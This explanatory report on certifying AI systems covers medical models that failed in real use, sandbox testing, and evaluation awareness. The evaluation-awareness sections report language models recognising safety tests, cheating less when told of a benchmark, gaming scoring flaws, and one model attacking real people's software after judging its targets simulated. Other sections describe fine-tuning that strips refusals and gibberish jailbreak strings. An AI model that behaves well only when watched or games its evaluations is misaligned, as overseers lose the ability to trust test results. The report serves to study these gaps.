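Epic Systems makes the patient-record software that many American hospitals use. It also sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

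*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a version of Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The researchers compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

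With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It also raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for someone who had sepsis.

Distribution shift doesn't explain the whole difference. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that responds to the order can look accurate on old records without giving the doctor any new information. In Michigan, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

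Results elsewhere varied widely. The meta-analysis pooled three studies and got an AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A certificate with a single accuracy figure would have misled most hospitals that relied on it. Being able to read the model wouldn't have prevented this. The first version was a logistic regression, not much more complicated than a credit scorecard, though Epic kept it proprietary.

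Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can adjust this one to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide to performance in real use.

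Even so, the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Hospitals that adjust the model locally also each run a slightly different one, so a national certificate would have to cover the method of adjustment. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

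### What the laboratory left out

Google built a system that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used it. The researchers visited the clinics over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses.

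The system was designed to reject poor photographs instead of guessing. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

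An accuracy figure doesn't reflect this problem because it leaves out rejected images. If a system accepts 80 per cent of images and gives a correct result for 90 per cent of those, only 72 per cent of all images get a correct result. A certifier therefore also needs the rejection rate, measured with ordinary staff and equipment.

During the study, Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, which spared some people an unnecessary journey (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system performed about as well as retina specialists, who were 93.5 per cent accurate. The laboratory tests had therefore not overestimated how well the system could read a good photograph,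 but they had left out the effects of lighting, queues and internet connections.

Sometimes a test environment leaves out something unrelated to medicine or AI. In 2023 a screening service in Aberdeen tried out an AI system for mammograms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that images from 4,992 women, 29 per cent of the total, never reached the AI because an old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes without activity. Testing the model on stored images could not have revealed this error.

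### Measuring the gap between sandbox and market

An online marketplace is hard to reproduce in a test environment without simplifying it, because its ranking algorithms interact with advertising auctions, changing prices and the reactions of millions of shoppers. Privacy law may also force the company to test with synthetic customers. *The reality gap*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, argues that regulators should stop demanding a perfect copy and measure how far the test environment departs from the live system.

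Oxera's example is an investigation into whether a marketplace favours its own products. Analysts would collect search rankings from both the sandbox and the live site. For each set, they would fit a statistical model that predicts a product's rank from factors such as its price, the seller's reputation and whether the marketplace owns the brand. They would then calculate how much each factor contributes to the predictions. One common way is to shuffle that factor's values among the products and see how much worse the predictions become. If ownership scores 0.35 in the live market but 0.05 in the sandbox, the sandbox is probably hiding the behaviour under investigation. (Oxera made up these figures as an illustration and reports no measurements from a real case.)

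The comparison is useful, but it can exaggerate or hide differences in how the algorithm behaves. If the sandbox contains very few of the marketplace's own products, ownership will explain little of the overall ranking there, even if the algorithm favours those products just as strongly. Matching scores don't prove that the algorithm behaves the same way in both environments, because a factor can matter equally in each but push the ranking in opposite directions. Oxera suggests separate analyses for particular product categories and for combinations of factors, which would catch some of these problems, but rare failures would still barely affect the scores.

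The method also needs data from the live system. It therefore suits a pilot with real users or an investigation of a product already on sale, but a certifier assessing an unreleased product has no live data to compare with the sandbox results.

### People who don't ask like testers

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on research in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers used the chatbots to assess a medical problem, they got worse results than with a Google search because of how they prompted the chatbots. A patient may leave out an important symptom that a doctor would usually include when writing a test question.

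Much smaller differences can matter too. In support of their case, Levy and Perl, who proposed the statistical certificate, cite a finding that minor changes to a prompt make leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests "at rates of 5–20 percent". The finding comes from Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They took 160 requests from AIR-Bench, a published collection of dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, and used software to produce 20 versions of each, varying details such as capital letters, punctuation and the phrasing of the instructions but keeping the harmful request the same. They gave every version to 11 models, and another language model judged the 35,200 answers.

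Stanovsky and colleagues calculated each model's average safety score for each wording. The gap between the best and worst wording was at least 5 per cent for most models and reached 20 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B. Some gap would appear by chance, but when they compared the wordings in pairs, a median of 11 of the 45 pairs differed significantly, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

Levy and Perl describe this result loosely. The 11 models were fairly small, mostly with between 7 and 70 billion weights, and were not the leading systems of the time. The percentages are also differences between average scores, so they don't measure how often a model changes its answer. If a new wording made a model refuse 16 requests it used to answer and answer 16 it used to refuse, its score would stay the same although a fifth of its decisions had changed. The true rate of switching could therefore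 be higher than these percentages.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour after release, but they only compared wordings within a benchmark and collected no data from real use. Their experiment shows, more narrowly, that a safety score based on one wording is unreliable. Testers can address this by sampling many wordings, as the researchers did, but they still have to guess which wordings users will choose.

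The paper's comparison with crash tests shows why this guess matters. Engineers expect a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour to do so at lower speeds, because they understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, so a model that refuses a request written in capital letters might not refuse the same request in lower case. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require human oversight of high-risk systems and audits of their outputs in real use. Perl, who co-wrote both papers, is more hopeful in the later one, which includes rephrased questions in the domain that a certificate covers.

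### When the world moves on

Google's mammography system is a recent example of a model that stayed the same while its surroundings changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running the system at 12 screening sites in London from November 2023 to February 2024. The system gives each mammogram a score and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score passes a threshold. The researchers had chosen a threshold for each of the two screening services using data mostly from about 2016.

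| | AI's recall rate | First human reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the human reader's. After about two weeks they adjusted the thresholds, which brought the recall rate within this limit at one service but not the other.

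The AI could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the old threshold no longer suited the new scores. Newer equipment was probably part of the reason. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9 per cent of women whose images came from a newer type of machine and 6.3 per cent of those from the same manufacturer's previous type. The human readers had also changed, and now recalled fewer healthy women. A certificate based on the 2016 images would have been right about the AUC but badly wrong about how many women the system would recall.

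### Narrowing the domain and releasing in stages

Authorities can approve a system only for stated operating conditions, as the FDA did when it authorised IDx-DR for one model of camera. A similar limit would have required Google to check its mammography system before anyone used it with the newer machines. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that detects when conditions fall outside those certified. A car could then pull over, for example, if it met extreme weather that its certificate didn't cover.

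This only works if the monitor can detect unfamiliar conditions, and someone has to test that too. It also doesn't help when the mix of familiar cases changes. In the worked example, every rare case was inside the domain from the start, and the failure rate still rose fivefold. A certificate would be more useful if it gave a separate failure rate for each important group and stated the assumed mix.

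In a silent trial, the system runs on real cases alongside existing practice, but nobody acts on its output. The London trial worked this way, so it exposed the bad threshold without causing any unnecessary recalls. But a silent trial can't show how people respond to the system. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describe a companion study in which pairs of mammogram readers saw the AI's opinion and made the final decision on disputed cases. The readers overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had correctly flagged, all of which a silent trial would have counted as successes.

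Staged release does reveal such reactions. The developer starts with a few sites where staff use the output, and expands only if the results stay within agreed limits. But the patients at those sites bear the early risk, and even 1,000 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 300. If the best-equipped hospitals volunteer first, later ones may get worse results.

### Monitoring in use

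Monitoring continues after release, when the number of cases is much larger. An operator can immediately track the inputs, such as the share of images from each type of machine, and the outputs, such as the recall rate. Outcomes matter more but take longer to learn. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up in their older data to find out which cancers screening had missed, and a lender has to wait to see which borrowers default. The London researchers got an early warning from recall rates, but a system could keep the same recall rate while recalling the wrong women.

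Small groups are especially hard to monitor. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking whether the AI works equally well for a group requires 150 to 200 cancers found by screening. The two London services found 73 in about two months among all the women in the study. At that pace, a group making up a tenth of the women would take more than three years to reach 150. Pooling national data would shorten the wait, but hospitals would first need to record details such as ethnicity consistently, which they currently don't.

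The system can also affect the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. If an alert instead leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, it can look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, but they say the problem has no standard solution.

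### Retesting and pre-approved changes

Repeating the test after each material update, as Levy and Perl propose, catches updates that make the model worse. It can miss changes in the conditions in which the model is used, especially if the assessor reuses the old test data. Google's mammography system would have passed a repeat test on images from 2016 while it was recalling too many women in London. Assessors need fresh cases, and they should also retest after changes such as new scanners, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

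Reviewing every update in full would be slow and could discourage developers from fixing problems. A US law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, the kind of plan NHS England proposed for its discharge tool. In the plan, the manufacturer explains how it will develop and test each change, and assesses the risks. Changes that pass the agreed tests then need no new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

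For a mammography system, such a plan might let the manufacturer reset the threshold at each hospital, using recent local images, if the system still caught a minimum share of known cancers. That would have suited the problem in London. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can make up for moderate drift but that major changes in imaging may require retraining. A plan could also allow retraining if the manufacturer anticipated the need.

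The FDA approves the test method before the updated model exists, so any blind spot in the method applies to every later version. Under such a plan, the lender could retrain its network every year and pass each time on a test file with hardly any high earners who had missed payments.

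## What if the system behaves differently because it is being tested?

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test, so the cars passed and would have passed again if retested. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

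Measurements outside the laboratory exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads, expecting good results. The engineers drove the cars in ordinary traffic with portable analysers on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens then passed in the California regulator's laboratory. The university published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed only when regulators threatened not to certify the next year's models.

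### Why more trials do not help

In the earlier example of distribution shift, a test contained too few rare cases, and an assessor who knew the true mix could correct for it. That correction isn't possible for the Volkswagens, because the test itself changed the result. This affected every laboratory run, so more runs would have given a more precise estimate of laboratory emissions without showing what the cars emitted on ordinary journeys.

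Suppose a system fails at rate q when it recognises a test and at rate p when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share r of the tests. The failure rate an assessor should expect to see is

r·q + (1 − r)·p

If the true failure rate in use is 1 per cent, and the system recognises 96 per cent of tests and never fails those, the assessor will see a failure rate of 0.04 per cent, one twenty-fifth of the true rate. An assessor who could identify the unrecognised trials could use only those. But 3,000 trials would include only 120 of them, and 120 trials without a failure give an upper limit of 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000. The 120 may also be unusual in other ways.

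### Makers who tune to the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but developers can distort a test without meaning to, because published test questions end up on web pages that are then used as training data. In 2024 researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known published set. The leading models' scores hardly dropped on the new problems, but some other models scored several percentage points lower, which suggests that they had partly memorised the published ones.

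A developer can also try many versions and submit the one that scores highest. In 2025 a study of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

Testers usually write new questions when a model might have seen the existing ones during training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Because the model might have already seen the older weaknesses, OpenAI also built a version of the test from weaknesses of the previous three months.

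Any trained model, however simple, can be tuned to a test. The maker of an eye-disease classifier could keep adjusting it until it did well on one hospital's test images. The IDx-DR trial guarded against this by freezing the software beforehand and having an outside firm hold the images.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distort a test's results without any help from their developers. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether the model states this or researchers measure it. Large language models may recognize tests because some of the text they learn from is about AI testing, and because many tests don't look much like ordinary requests. Most leading models write out some reasoning before they answer, and researchers sometimes find remarks in it about being tested.

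In May 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. A few months later, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test.

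The figures are much higher in late 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports this result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's system card (its technical report on a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, describes more signs of awareness of being tested than before. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from the earlier GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect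 safety tests* (2026) describes research that found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking models, because the researchers used different tests and counted different things. A model that considers whether it is being tested also does not necessarily believe that it is. The 96 per cent figure needs a comparison with ordinary conversations, because a model that raised the possibility of a test just as often in those would be no better than chance at telling tests from real use.

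In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared four settings for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model: real conversations, real conversations replayed with a new final answer, alignment tests, and tests of capabilities such as mathematics and programming.

| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
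|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | None found |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test far less often. Counting such remarks therefore doesn't show how many tests a model could recognise, and it may also miss awareness that affects an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe."

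### Does suspicion change what a model does?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave exactly as it would otherwise, in which case the test result is still good evidence. This is the standard in Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which the model may say that it suspects a test but should act as though the consequences could be real. Checking whether a model meets that standard requires comparing its behaviour when it is more and less suspicious.

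Anthropic has tried to identify when suspicion of being tested affects behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a certifier could ignore suspicion that made the model slightly more polite, but if suspicion stopped the model from sabotaging someone's files, the audit would be close to worthless.

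An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly changed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers identified patterns of internal activity that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them linked to fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing some of these patterns while the model worked made it mention tests much less and misbehave more. Its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising that they were tests. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a pattern that responds to fake content may also have other useful functions, and disrupting those could have caused the misbehaviour.

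peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried the opposite and raised suspicion. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. One added sentence told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57 to 53. On an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 still cheated. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the figures cover one honeypot and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier post. Even so, a drop of that size is hard to put down to chance.

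By contrast, OpenAI researchers found that all six models they studied did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), examined how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. The correct objective and an incorrect one moved the success rate in opposite directions. The models with the biggest gaps between tests and real use were also those that most often named a wrong objective in their reasoning.

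These two results conflict less than they seem to. The sentence peralice added disclosed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen may also have found no effect because the models had already recognised the evaluation, as GPT-5.2 could nearly always do, so telling them about it added nothing.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved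 similarly, but to a lesser degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the ground that the model knew the situation was not real. The July incident strongly supports their view, because the same reasoning led the model to attack real people. Good behaviour deserves less credit when the model might have known it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on awareness.

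Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. A certifier would approve a model that was better trained and might refuse one that was only more aware of the test, but the test score would be the same in both cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

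### Which systems this concerns

A fixed image classifier gives the same output for a given photograph whether it comes from a trial or a clinic. The same is true of the toy loan network, because none of its three input numbers indicates who is asking. If such a system does worse after release, the inputs have changed or the maker tuned it to the test. A dishonest maker could put a Volkswagen-style switch around the model, but that switch would be ordinary code, which a reviewer can read.

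A language model's output also depends on its input, plus some randomness, but the input may include pages of instructions, files and earlier messages, which contain many signs of whether they come from a test or from real use. The problem is probably worst for agents, which can look around their environment as they work. It should matter less for a narrow product such as SmartGuideline, an assistant that answers doctors' questions from approved guidance, because a question about leg ulcers looks much the same in a test and in a surgery.

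Driving systems are an intermediate case. A network may respond differently to a simulator's images than to real ones because the simulated images look artificial, without detecting that it is being tested. This is distribution shift, which more realistic images would reduce.

### Secret tests and fresh tests

Keeping test cases secret works well against tuning a model to the test. If the developer must hand over a frozen model before the assessor draws test cases at random from the operational domain, the developer can prepare only by making the model good across the whole domain.

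Keeping a test private does little to stop a model from recognising it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified 98.9 and 99.5 per cent of those from two private tests, compared with 99.9 and 100 per cent from two public ones. The format was enough for the model to recognise a test, even if it hadn't seen the questions before.

Keeping test cases secret also prevents outsiders from checking the assessor's work, and Levy and Perl's statistical certificate is only useful if other assessors can repeat the test. An authority could publish each set of cases after using it and then write a new one, but this costs more and makes results from different years harder to compare. At the least, developers should state which tests they built after training finished, as OpenAI began to do for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

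### Tests that look like ordinary use

The replayed conversations in the table come from a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is a forecast of how common it will be after release. Because the conversations are real, the new model takes them for tests about as rarely as it does live ones.

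The researchers checked their forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, they could compare their method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Their method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 using the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

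An error of that size would make a bound on the failure rate useless, though the method would still be useful for finding problems before release. A more fundamental limit is that a random sample of conversations contains few emergencies. The study was designed to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 replies per 100,000. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not appear, so testers have to construct the dangerous situation themselves. Models recognise constructed situations as tests most easily. For now, it is hard to design a single test that is realistic and also covers rare dangers.

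Agents also raise a practical difficulty, because nobody should run an untested agent on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the files and services the agent would use. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session in only 11.6 per cent of pairs. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

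The method depends on private conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough for an independent group to notice a large problem, but an authority that wants to certify a product should ask for the recent private data.

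### Unannounced checks in use

In response to the Volkswagen scandal, Europe has required new car models since September 2017 to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. A manufacturer can still prepare for an announced road test, so authorities also check cars that are already on sale.

The EU's general market surveillance rules, which predate the AI Act, let authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and the Act allows them to use this power remotely for AI products. An inspector could open an ordinary customer account with the company that sells the CV-ranking tool and submit job applications to the tool for a month. For a language model, the inspector's requests would still have to look like a customer's.

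Developers can watch real use directly and on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which people search for bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it may detect harm only after it has occurred. It also often relies on the model's written reasoning to show what the model was trying to do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

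### Raising and lowering suspicion on purpose

An assessor can measure the effect of suspicion by running the same cases twice, once unchanged and once with a statement that this is a test. Similar failure rates are reassuring, but a large gap like the one peralice found means that the ordinary score isn't a safe guide to real use. As with any other test, the comparison needs few runs when failures are common and many when they are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an assessor needs about 23,500 runs in each condition.

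The comparison can also be falsely reassuring. If a model already suspects a test in nearly every run, as Mythos 5.2 did, telling it that it is being tested can hardly raise that suspicion, and the two rates will match even if the model would behave differently in real use. Assessors therefore need to lower suspicion too. Telling a model that a situation is real may not work, because a tester could say the same thing. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered suspicion by altering the model's internal activity. This requires white-box access, which the AI Act lets a notified body request only as a last resort.

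## What can inspecting a model's internals show that testing cannot?

An assessor who can change a model's internal activity, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, can run experiments that ordinary queries don't allow. Casper and colleagues make the general case for giving auditors such access, based on a review of other people's experiments rather than their own. In 2024 they had strong evidence that access to a model's weights helps auditors search for failures, but much less evidence that auditors can learn what they need by interpreting its internal workings.

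### Searching for failures with the weights

Suppose an assessor wants to find a tiny change to a photograph that makes a classifier mislabel it. Many classifiers receive a colour photograph as a list of 150,528 numbers. With the model's weights, the assessor can calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each number would affect the score for a wrong label, in one pass. The assessor then shifts every number in the direction that raises that score, and repeats.

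With black-box access, the simplest way to get the same information is to change one number at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries per step and works only if the system returns its scores as well as its chosen label. More sophisticated black-box methods need fewer queries but give rougher estimates. Many experiments on image classifiers support this, and white-box attacks dominate research in that field.

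The evidence on language models is more mixed. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients are harder to use. Still, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a white-box search on openly available models and trying the results on the closed ones. The search produced strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. But it also showed that an assessor can sometimes benefit from white-box methods without the target's weights. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and recommend using both.

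Fine-tuning is another way to search for hidden capabilities. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but several experiments found that further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed the refusals. An assessor who can only send queries would see the refusals and might conclude that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, because users can then remove the refusals themselves.

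Casper and colleagues also recommend attacking a model by altering its internal activity directly, instead of searching for an input that produces the same change. Some studies of image classifiers suggest that models that withstand these attacks also withstand hostile inputs. But the alterations may cause failures that no real input could trigger, so the assessor needs to confirm any failure with an actual input.

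### Tracing a failure to its cause

A black-box test may reveal a fault without showing which part of the system to fix. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks certain words. An outside tester can't easily tell which, but a certifier needs to know because another company might buy the model without the filter.

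Training data can reveal problems that neither the weights nor the outputs make obvious. Researchers who searched widely used collections of training images found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked. An assessor would still have to test how this material affected a model. The developer's documents can also save an auditor time. Suitable settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months to work out, and an auditor who receives the developer's settings can skip that work.

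Casper and colleagues make a sensible argument for giving auditors data and documents, but they cite no trial in which auditors who had that material found more faults than auditors who didn't.

### A statement about every input

Formal verification is the clearest example of what inspection can provide and testing cannot. Verification tools use a network's weights to try to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region.

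The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that gives an unmanned aircraft advice on how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

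Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

*For every input in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and on a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, and in which the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.*

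An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.14 radians would mean the two aircraft were flying in opposite directions. At these speeds they would meet in less than a second, so "clear of conflict" would be a terrible answer.

The loan network shows how such a proof works. Each of its two intermediate units is either on or off (giving zero), so there are four combinations, each with its own linear formula for the final sum z. To check that a missed payment never lowers the estimated risk, an analyst can go through all four:

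| h₁ | h₂ | Change in z for each missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | +0.9 |
| Off | On | +1.2 |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | −0.3 |

Only the last combination breaks the rule. The analyst then uses linear programming, a routine calculation, to check whether any applicant belongs to it. The applicant on €150,000 does, and this counterexample shows that the property is false. If no applicant had belonged to it, the analyst would have proved the property for everyone.

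Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, avoids going through them all. It searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing a unit's output to differ from the value its input should produce, then repairs the mismatches. It splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit several times. It also works out which units can have only one state in the region. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, this step determined the states of all the others.

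Reluplex searched for counterexamples to the head-on property in the 42 networks to which the property applied, and found none in just under eight hours total. It showed that another property was false by finding a case where a network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed that discrepancy, so testing can find some of the same faults. Reluplex ran out of time on a few other questions.

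### Proof compared with sampling

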